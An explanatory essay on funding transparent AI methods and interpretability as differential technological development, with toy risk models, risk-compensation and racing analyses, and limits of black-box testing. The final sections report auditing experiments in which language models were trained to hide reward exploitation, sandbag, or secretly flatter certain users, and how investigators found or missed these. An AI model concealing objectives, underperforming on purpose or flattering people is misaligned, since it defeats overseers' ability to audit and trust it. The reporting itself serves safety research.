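# Favouring transparent AI methods in research funding as a way to make advanced AI safer

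## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

Differential technological development is a strategy for lowering the risks of new technology by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. It speeds up those that reduce risk and slows those that increase it. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, applied the strategy to AI research methods in a MIRI blog post, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He suggested that investing disproportionately in transparent AI methods, and in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent, would raise the odds that future AI systems are safe and reliable.

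Transparency here means the degree to which people can examine a system's workings and find out how it reaches its outputs. In AI policy, the word also often means a company's openness about its conduct. A company could publish all its safety tests and still sell a system whose workings nobody can understand.

### Steering the order of technologies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), while discussing bans on technology. He thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. For some inventions, such as destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people have some control over how fast each technology develops, and potentially over the order in which technologies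 arrive. He therefore recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom also included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, on his list of technologies to promote, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would now put work on superintelligence in that category. He takes such reversals as a sign that it is often unclear which technologies belong there.

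Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, worked the idea out for governments and research funders. (They later published a peer-reviewed version under another name, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).) Their starting point was climate policy, where support for low-emission energy had shown that the timing of one technology can reduce the harm from another. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

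- Safety technologies modify the risky technology so that it does less harm.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits at less risk.

Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples of safety, defensive and substitute technologies in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on the same paper. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it alters the fossil-fuel power plant. He classes seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the car's basic technology alone, although one could as easily call them modifications of the car. Clean energy is a substitute for fossil fuel.

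Muehlhauser wrote nine years before this vocabulary existed, but it fits both parts of his proposal. The first part concerns inherently transparent methods, which are designed so that people can read the meaning of their working parts without a separate explanation. A short list of explicit rules for approving a loan is a simple example. Such a method would be a substitute technology if developers used it to build a system they would otherwise have built with an opaque method, and if it provided similar benefits. Any capability cost of transparency, meaning performance lost or extra computation needed when a transparent method replaces an opaque one, makes the second condition harder to meet. A transparent system that can do only some of an opaque system's tasks is a substitute only for people who don't need the others.

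The other arm of the proposal covers tools for inspecting systems that developers have built by opaque methods. These tools count as safety technologies, although the fit is a little loose because a tool that only reads a system does not modify it. Sandberg, however, includes tools for monitoring compliance among safety technologies, and researchers hope to do more than read. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, describes the aim as converting a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand, so that they can better judge whether the model has dangerous capabilities or is being deceptive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, adds the possibility of intervening on the parts of a model that correspond to deception or malice. The modification is whatever developers do in response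 to what they find, such as altering the model, retraining it or declining to release it, and the tool makes people safer only if developers act.

### Neural networks, weights and training

The opaque method that matters most here is the neural network, a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a great many small calculations. The units that do these calculations stand in layers. Each unit takes the numbers arriving from the layer before, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and puts the total through a simple fixed function:

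output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is another adjustable number. A common choice for f replaces any negative total with zero and leaves positive totals alone. The result goes to units in the next layer. A person could do the calculation for any single unit by hand.

A training procedure sets the weights, rather than programmers choosing them. Starting from random values, the procedure feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this with further examples an enormous number of times. A language model is a neural network trained this way on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting one piece of text, adding it to the text so far, and predicting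 again.

The designers of a network therefore know its training procedure thoroughly but know very little about the network it produces. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Such a system is opaque, even though its owner has every number in it, because the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. A simpler system might score a loan application by multiplying the applicant's income by one weight and the applicant's debt by another, then adding the results. Each of those weights is easy to interpret. The weight on debt, for example, is the number of points an applicant loses for each extra thousand pounds owed. An opaque system has several layers of units between the application and the score. A typical weight links, say, the 212th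 unit of one layer to the ninth unit of the next, and neither unit stands for anything anyone has named. A loan officer could recompute the score exactly from the weights and still have no idea why the applicant failed.

Engineers had complained of this well before 2013, and Muehlhauser quoted several of them. Rodvold (1999) wrote that inspecting a network's weights and connections generally gives developers little explicit information about why it produced a given result. Kurd (2005) attributed the problem to a network's behaviour being spread across its weights and links. Muehlhauser added the example of emulating a whole human brain on a computer. Even if someone could build such an emulation today and store every bit of it in a searchable database, he wrote, it would be mostly a black box, because neuroscientists do not yet know how the brain works.

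An opaque system, or black box, is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow, even when they have every number in it. Opacity depends on what people understand as well as what they can see, so a system can become less opaque without changing. Post hoc interpretability is a set of techniques for making an already trained network less opaque by finding out what it computes.

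### The post of 2013

Muehlhauser set out "one common view", assembled largely from quotations. He found the field's consensus difficult to identify and did not claim to report it. On this view, testing a system as a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and being able to inspect the system allows further checks. But many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. Systems built on logic are typically easier to inspect than statistical ones, but statistical methods are more widely used. Some researchers were trying to make statistical methods more transparent.

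Much of the support came from safety engineering. Nusser (2009) reported that experts in fields where a malfunction can injure or kill are suspicious of neural networks, even ones that are highly accurate on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will do well on every possible input. Nusser also wrote that rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well than neural networks, which are hard to interpret. Muehlhauser cited a graph by Schultz and Cronin (2003) that showed the same trend by placing a handful of methods according to their flexibility and transparency. This is weak evidence for a general law, and he acknowledged that the sample was tiny, but he believed the trend held more broadly. He thought reliability should come before capability where safety is critical, especially for artificial general intelligence.

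He then went through three families of methods.

**Machine learning** covers the many ways in which programs learn from data. Muehlhauser's main example of an opaque method is the neural network. Programmers can much more easily inspect a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, or a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by probabilities. But Muehlhauser noted that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. He also mentioned early attempts to extract readable rules from neural networks so that engineers could analyse the rules for safety, and called those methods fairly primitive.

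**Evolutionary algorithms** produce candidate solutions by semi-random mutation and recombination, and keep those that score well. The programmer decides how candidates are scored but does not control how they achieve their scores. Mitchell (1998) observed that evolved programs are often very long and full of irrelevant parts, and that finding the part that does the job by hand is usually laborious and sometimes almost impossible.

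**Logical methods** express a system's knowledge and rules of reasoning as statements with exact meanings, which people typically write by hand. Anyone who knows the notation can read the statements and look for contradictions. Some of these systems can also be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that they meet a written specification. By 2013 engineers had applied such proofs to systems including flight control, pacemakers and compilers. Muehlhauser acknowledged that such proofs have limits. He quoted Fox (1993), who said that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use, and Bowen and Hinchey (1995), who described a celebrated project in which formal techniques covered only about a tenth of the system.

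The proposal takes up two sentences near the end. Muehlhauser wrote that the common view suggests an opportunity for differential technological development, in which people who want safe and reliable AI can invest disproportionately both in transparent methods and in ways to make usually opaque methods more transparent. His wording for the second category is broad enough to include both post hoc interpretability and changes to training that make a network more readable from the start. He did not name a sum or a funder, or rank the methods. "Disproportionately" presumably means more than these lines of work would otherwise receive.

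Three caveats follow. First, 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but the order could change at 100,000 of each, since people can at least query the network for the probability of a particular claim. Second, the categories may not be the right ones. A programmer can express the same probabilistic model of the world in logic or as a Bayesian network, so the label may predict little about transparency. Third, it is unclear how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the quality of the user interface through which people inspect it.

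Muehlhauser wrote the post as much to raise these caveats as to present the proposal. He said at the outset that he was presenting the common view to introduce complications and open questions that he thought deserved investigation. He offered the investment idea as something that view suggests, and immediately called the caveats serious. A finding that AI methods lose their transparency at scale, for example, would answer one of his questions rather than prove him wrong. The stronger claim that funders should act on the proposal now needs arguments he did not try to supply.

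### After deep learning became dominant

The post devotes one short paragraph to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and describes it as "another popular machine learning technique" that tends not to be transparent. That description was fair when several families of methods still competed, but it would not be now. Barez and colleagues consider neural networks likely to be among the most consequential things people ever make. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what the models can do and what people know about how they do it, which may widen as the models grow.

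The change affects the two arms of the proposal differently. To serve as a substitute, an inherently transparent method now has to provide benefits similar to those of a large language model, a competitor that decision trees and hand-written rules did not face in 2013. For inspection tools, the change created both demand and systems to study. A research field called mechanistic interpretability developed to study the internal mechanisms of neural networks and how they relate to behaviour. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe its input with only a few active features at a time. Muehlhauser's post mentioned an early example in a footnote, noting that Ng (2011) had used a sparse autoencoder and then visualised what its units responded to in images. By the middle of 2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using sparse autoencoders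 to extract features from models with billions of adjustable numbers.

The people who do this work still disagree about whether it reduces risk. Barez and colleagues organise their survey around whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

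## How extra investment is supposed to lower risk

Muehlhauser did not explain how extra funding would make AI systems safer. For his suggestion to work, four things must happen. First, the funded research must produce better transparent methods or better tools for inspecting opaque systems. Second, developers must adopt them. Third, people who inspect the systems must find dangerous flaws that testing would have missed. Fourth, the developers must correct the flaws or withhold the systems. If any step fails completely, the risk stays the same.

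### What has to be true at each step

Extra funding improves the research only if a lack of money is holding it back. If progress depends mainly on ideas nobody has had yet, doubling the grants may double the number of papers without producing much progress. The money also has to add to what developers would have spent anyway. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* uses "crowding out" for cases where a developer does less safety work because outsiders do more. Finally, the results have to come in time, because a tool for interpreting this year's models is not much use once developers have moved on to a different design.

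A developer who switches to a transparent method gives up the opaque system and whatever only that system could do, while one who adopts an inspection tool keeps the system and pays for the inspection. Either kind of research lowers the risk only if the people who build the dangerous systems adopt its results. For example, banks could switch to readable rules for approving loans without changing the risk from the most capable language models.

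Inspection then has to find flaws that tests miss. A tool that finds only what testers already catch may save them time, but it does not make anyone safer. Developers also need to tell real flaws from false alarms, because they will soon ignore a tool that flags every model.

Finally, someone with the authority to delay a release has to act on the finding. A company that learns of a flaw a week before launch has a strong incentive to call it minor. If it does try to fix the flaw, it has to remove the flaw itself and not just the sign that the tool detects.

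Some reasons for wanting transparency don't depend on all this. Researchers have offered at least four motives for the work:

- Understanding how present networks function could improve forecasts of how soon much more capable ones will arrive, although sceptics think forecasters would learn more by studying other inputs first.
- Transparency may be necessary for safety, because it is hard to see how else anyone could rule out misbehaviour that emerges in situations the developers did not foresee.
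- It would give developers a chance to look for catastrophic faults before release.
- It would have some value even if advanced AI turned out to be safe by default, for example by making systems more robust.

Someone who cares mainly about forecasting could support the research even if no developer ever adopted its tools. But the argument that it would make AI systems safer depends on using it to rule out misbehaviour and to check systems before release, and both uses require all four steps to work.

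### A toy model

An invented example shows how the quantities interact. Let R be the chance that a system goes into use with a dangerous flaw that nobody caught:

R = f[q(1 − t) + (1 − q)(1 − o)]

Here f is the chance that a system has a dangerous flaw, and q is the share of systems that developers build with transparent methods. Testing and inspection together catch a flaw with probability t in a transparent system and o in an opaque one.

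Suppose developers build 2,000 systems, and 10% of them, or 200, have a dangerous flaw. If 5% of systems are transparent, 10 of the flawed ones are transparent and 190 are opaque. Inspectors catch 80% of the flaws in transparent systems and 30% of those in opaque systems. They miss 2 flaws in the transparent systems and 133 in the opaque ones, so 135 of the 2,000 systems have an undetected flaw, a risk of 6.75%. The table shows what happens when a funder changes one or two of the numbers.

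| Change | Flaws missed per 2,000 systems | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 6.75% |
| Transparent share rises from 5% to 15% | 125 | 6.25% |
| Catch rate in opaque systems rises from 30% to 40% | 116 | 5.8% |
| Catch rate in transparent systems rises from 80% to 90% | 134 | 6.7% |
| Transparent share rises to 15% and opaque catch rate to 40% | 108 | 5.4% |

Tripling the share of transparent systems lowers risk less than modestly improving the tools for opaque ones, because the tools apply to 95% of all systems and the switch affects only the 10% that change over. Improving methods that are already transparent has almost no effect unless it persuades more people to adopt them.

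In general, each percentage point added to o lowers the risk by f(1 − q) points, and each point added to q lowers it by f(t − o) points. Better tools for opaque systems therefore lower the risk more per point as long as 1 − q is larger than t − o. With these numbers, the advantage reverses once transparent systems make up more than half of the total. If opaque systems were nearly impossible to inspect, with t at 95% and o at 5%, it would reverse once transparent systems made up more than a tenth.

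Raising q by a point may not cost the same as raising o by a point, and nobody knows either cost. At the starting values, a point of o is worth 1.9 points of q, so a funder should prefer transparent methods if the same money would raise their share by nearly twice as many points as it would raise the catch rate.

The formula treats all flaws as equally dangerous, so it understates the value of investing in tools if the most capable systems are both the most dangerous and the most likely to be opaque. It also assumes that developers act on every flaw they find. If they acted on only half, the gain from either kind of investment would halve.

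### When safer systems invite more risk

The formula also assumes that f, the frequency of dangerous flaws, stays the same as the tools improve, but it may not. Risk compensation is the tendency of people to use a system more dangerously once it becomes safer, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. A developer with better inspection tools might release a more capable model, or release it sooner. In the example, improving the catch rate by a third cut the risk from 6.75% to 5.8%. If developers responded by taking chances that raised f by about a sixth, from 0.10 to about 0.116, the risk would return to 6.75%.

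The idea owes much to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, many later studies in other settings found little or no such effect, though the evidence for it in NASCAR racing is especially strong. As an example from AI, the essay suggests that training on human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable language models, because it makes the models more reliable.

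To show when the effect should be large, the essay works through the case of a single developer who chooses how capable a system to deploy. In its simplest version the developer wants to maximise

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

C is the system's capability, measured by how much the developer values it. S is the amount of safety work that others have done, and e^(−C/S) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The constant k is how much worse the developer considers a catastrophe than life without AI. If S is larger than k, the developer does best to choose C = S − k. Otherwise, the developer does best not to deploy the system.

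If k is zero, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is always about 37%, because doubling the safety work leads the developer to double the capability, which exactly cancels the benefit. If k is positive, which the essay considers more typical, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The chance of avoiding one falls from 61% when S is twice k to 47% when S is four times k. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

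Flying did eventually become very safe, however, because pilots have little to gain by taking more risk. Flying as recklessly as possible would save their passengers only a few minutes, whereas the formula lets a developer keep gaining by adding capability. Compensation should therefore be large only where danger makes people hold back a great deal. A commenter on the essay called this condition "meaningful restraint" and saw little of it in AI at the time. A developer already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to better tools. Compensation also takes time, and systems are safer until it happens. The essay concludes that compensation is probably only partial in most cases.

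#### Competition

Competition gives companies a further reason to trade safety for performance. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this trade-off, and the group Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive tool. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems with people's values with little loss of performance. They tell every company and government, but a few years later the systems on sale are as risky as before. In the model, this can happen because accepting more risk lets a company build a more capable system and so beat its rivals. The discovery makes systems safer at any given level of performance, and each company responds by raising performance.

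The outcome depends on where the companies start. If they already operate at a level where further performance would be prohibitively expensive, they cannot use better tools to gain performance, so the risk always falls. If concern for safety is keeping them well below that level, competition may push them to use all of a small improvement in tools for performance, and only a large improvement is sure to lower the risk. Better tools may therefore do the most good at companies that care little about safety. The model can also produce a net increase in risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

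Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated partial compensation using a model in which three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the prospects of all three, but a laboratory that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. If each month of safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories raise the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

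These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by another group, the AI Futures Project, and does not offer it as an estimate. The direction of the result is more informative than its size. If developers gave back 30% of the gain in the toy example, f would rise to about 0.105 and the risk would settle near 6.1%, still below 6.75%. Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, audits can lower risk but do not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up.

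In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier actions. The experiment did not test what happens when safety tools improve, but it suggests that a funder should worry about the developers in second and third place, who may be the least willing to stop and inspect. However, in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is only moderate or the state is not very capable.

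#### What form the money takes

Funding can also do harm if developers may spend it as they like. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled competitors who divide their computing power between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B·X₁^β

s = A·X₂^α·p^(−θ)

X₁ is the computing power a developer spends on performance, and X₂ is what it spends on safety. A and B measure how productive the spending is, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow as spending rises. The number s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. θ measures the safety tax, and when θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

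Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer receives four times as much computing power, which it divides in the same proportions as before. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 41%. If θ is 1.5, they worsen by 29%, because the extra performance does more harm than the extra safety work does good. For identical competitors who choose their own spending, Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing power reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β. They solved the model numerically for many values but did not prove this result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which also models firms that split resources between speed and safety, has a similar result. More resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on the size of the market.

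Neither model includes a better inspection tool, which would presumably raise A or lower θ. But both models give funders a reason to pay for the inspection itself rather than subsidise a developer's general budget or computing costs.

A funder should also avoid overstating how well the tools work. Suppose new tools raise the catch rate in opaque systems from 30% to 40%, but developers believe it is 50%. If they take on extra risk until they think the total is back at 6.75%, f rises to about 0.139 and the true risk is 8.1%. Accurate tools can have the opposite effect, because a developer who sees evidence of deception inside a model may become more cautious. Risk compensation is therefore a weaker objection to tools that reveal dangers people had underestimated than to tools that mainly reassure them.

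### Objections to steering technology at all

The strategy behind the proposal has critics, including Nielsen, whose doubts about which technologies reduce risk extend well beyond superintelligence. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be readier to strike first. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or they might give companies and governments a way to influence people. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who withholds it from the other side. When Nielsen discusses such cases, well-informed people often tell him there is no ambiguity, but some say the technology is obviously defensive and others say it is obviously offensive.

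Tools for understanding neural networks are open to the same doubt, since the knowledge that exposes a flaw might also help someone build a more capable model. Nielsen still thinks it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology, such as flame-retardant building materials, is defensive. He thinks the long-run effects of new technologies are much harder to classify. He recommends that people from diverse backgrounds evaluate each line of work independently and repeat the evaluation regularly. In the toy model, they would ask whether the work raises o by enough to outweigh any increase in f. This is hard to measure, but it is a factual question, which is often not true of whether a technology is defensive.

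Another objection is that technologies will be developed regardless of what anyone wants. Bostrom largely accepted this for technologies with great commercial potential, but his strategy and Muehlhauser's proposal require only some influence over which technologies come first. A tool developed a year before a dangerous model can help even if nobody could have prevented the model.

Nielsen also thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He suggests that public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them, despite their commercial potential. Monopolies can also cause delay. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China.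 Nielsen guesses that a competitor might need more than a decade to catch up. Steering requires the ability to foresee a technology's effects and to change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are sometimes feasible.

Extra money for inspection tools changes little if companies would develop them anyway. Nielsen's account of the market suggests which tools they would neglect. When the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, suffered a series of crashes, everyone could see who had died and which aircraft was responsible, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. Nielsen calls this feedback the safety loop. It works badly when the harm falls on third parties, comes late or is hard to measure. On this account, companies will pay for tools that prevent embarrassing failures in front of customers. They will probably underinvest in tools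 for finding rare flaws that could harm everyone, so a funder can add most there.

### Amodei's race between interpretability and capability

The best-known restatement of the argument is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He accepts that nobody can halt AI progress but thinks people can change the order in which they build things: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He wants researchers to learn how to examine a model's inner workings before models become overwhelmingly powerful. His long-run aim is a kind of brain scan for models that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems they found, and scan it again.

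Amodei therefore defends only one part of Muehlhauser's proposal, the tools for opaque systems. He assumes that developers will keep building large neural networks, and in that situation the toy model also favours tools. He also gives developers a commercial reason to adopt them. Some customers need explanations, as in mortgage lending, where the law requires them, and Anthropic intended to use interpretability to win such customers. He invited competitors who disliked that prospect to invest more themselves.

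The essay is mostly about whether interpretability will be ready before very powerful AI arrives. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a scan that reliably diagnoses even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the scan. Anthropic also set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That goal is compatible with his bet if detecting "most model problems" is a lower standard than reliably diagnosing very advanced AI, though it may simply have been ambitious. When he wrote the essay, Anthropic had identified over 30 million features, or internal patterns that match a concept, in one medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

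To close the gap, Amodei asked companies to invest more in interpretability, and academics and independent researchers to join the field. He did not want governments to require scans yet, because it was unclear what a law should require, but he favoured making companies disclose how they test their models. He also supported restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years. They could spend part of that lead waiting for interpretability to improve. Muehlhauser had proposed only speeding up the safer work, while Amodei's proposal also includes slowing something down, the other half of Bostrom's strategy. By Amodei's dates, two years would not quite be enough unless research also sped up.

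*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, repeats the comparison of dates for policymakers. It attributes the estimate of five to ten years to "AI companies", but the source it cites is Amodei's essay, so the memo restates his forecast and does not independently confirm it.

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disputes the hope that interpretability will provide a dependable scan for deception, and recommends it as one useful safeguard among several. If that is right, it is a serious problem for anyone who planned to rely on the scan alone, but a less serious one for the case for funding. In the toy model, inspectors who catch 40% of flaws in opaque systems instead of 30% are still unreliable, but they stop 19 more flawed systems out of every 2,000.

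## What looking inside a system adds to testing it

Muehlhauser's proposal assumes that people can establish a system's reliability more easily when they can examine its workings. Testers can learn a good deal without looking inside, so the value of inspection depends partly on what they cannot learn from outside testing.

### The limits of outside testing

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open:

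p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation, the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact counts for 95% confidence. Showing that the failure rate is below one in ten takes 29 tests with no failures, one in a hundred takes 299, and one in a thousand takes 2,995. One in a million takes about three million. With a failure rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answered a billion messages a day would still fail about a thousand times a day.

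The tests also have to be independent and representative of real use. A thousand rewordings of the same question are closer to one test than to a thousand. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better during it, even three million tests without a failure show only how it behaves when tested. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a procedure for certifying that a system is safe to release, but it still assumes independent inputs.

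Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied similar reasoning to sets of prompts that try to draw harmful answers from language models. If a model safely answers all 520 prompts in one such set, AdvBench, the odds that its harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise about 14-fold, which is strong evidence. But the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise only 1.3-fold. For harms that are rare enough, Kaur thinks people should stop asking for larger sets of prompts and look for another kind of evidence.

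Inspection could provide evidence that a system is safe, if the tools can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. Suppose a hypothetical procedure raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If it raises no alarm, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in a thousand. But if the procedure also raised an alarm for 85% of safe systems, the absence of an alarm would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A tool's false alarms therefore matter as much as its successes.

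#### Life-critical software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs for jobs such as controlling an aircraft, which might be allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that reliable fails about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

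Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took failure data from an experimental program and assumed the program would keep improving at the same rate. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Flight software is hard to test partly because it handles about ten inputs a second, which gives it 360,000 chances to fail on each flight. If a system received only one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard. Language models are closer to this case, since developers can run many copies at once and most users send messages slowly. But a person or another program also has to judge whether each answer is acceptable, which can take much longer than producing the answer.

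Butler and Finelli also examined whether some knowledge of a system's structure could solve the statistical problem. One popular design runs three versions of a program, written by separate teams, and takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. The calculation is invalid if the failures aren't independent. Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption of independence by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than it would predict. People working separately on the same problem apparently make some of the same mistakes.

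Testers also cannot show that very reliable programs fail independently, because joint failures are too rare to observe. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show none. Knowing that a system has three parts therefore adds little unless someone can justify a claim about how the parts behave together.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim for software is fairly modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

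### An input that random tests miss

When Muehlhauser invited readers to discuss the MIRI post online, one used quicksort, a common method for sorting a list, as a small example of what testing misses. Quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and treats each group the same way. If the chosen item usually falls near the middle, the groups shrink quickly, and sorting 1,000 items takes around 11,000 comparisons. If it is always the smallest or largest item left, each step removes only that item, and the total rises to 499,500.

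A tester who tried a simple version of the sorting program quicksort on 1,000 large random lists would probably conclude that it was always fast. The chance that a random ordering of 1,000 different items produces the slowest case is less than one in 10²²⁶⁶. But however rare that case is on ordinary lists, an attacker who took the program apart could see how it chooses the items it compares the others with, construct a list that triggers the slowest case, and use it to bring down a system that relies on the program.

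Another commenter called the example unfair, because black-box testing need not be random and serious testers would soon have found the slow case. This is a reasonable reply for quicksort. The simplest version always picks the first item, so a list that is already in order slows it down, and experienced testers routinely try such lists. But they know to try them because people have studied how sorting programs work inside. Testers have no such experience with an unfamiliar system. The same commenter more or less conceded this, writing that nobody knew how to test "an abstract, novel, complex system" properly as a black box.

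### Auditing models with planted flaws

Researchers test whether inspection helps with language models by planting a flaw in a model and asking someone else to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known such experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting faults in how its answers were scored, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

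The experiment showed that people can uncover a concealed objective. It is weaker evidence about how much access matters, because four teams are too few to separate the effect of what they could see from the skill of their members. Marks and colleagues also used unusual ways of prompting the model, which do not require seeing its internals. Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran another such game with models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and found that outside access was not enough to identify them.

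Games with human investigators are hard to repeat, because people can't search again for an objective they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit it. The investigator could always hold ordinary conversations with a model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

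With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them looks inside the model. They use a second AI to supply many different prompts, and they put the model in unusual positions, such as writing the user's half of a conversation. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it was made to write as a user, it wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and with this clue the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. None of the tools that look inside the model helped with that behaviour.

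Internal tools did help with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which alters a model's internal numbers to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Models altered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, so the investigator pursued false leads.

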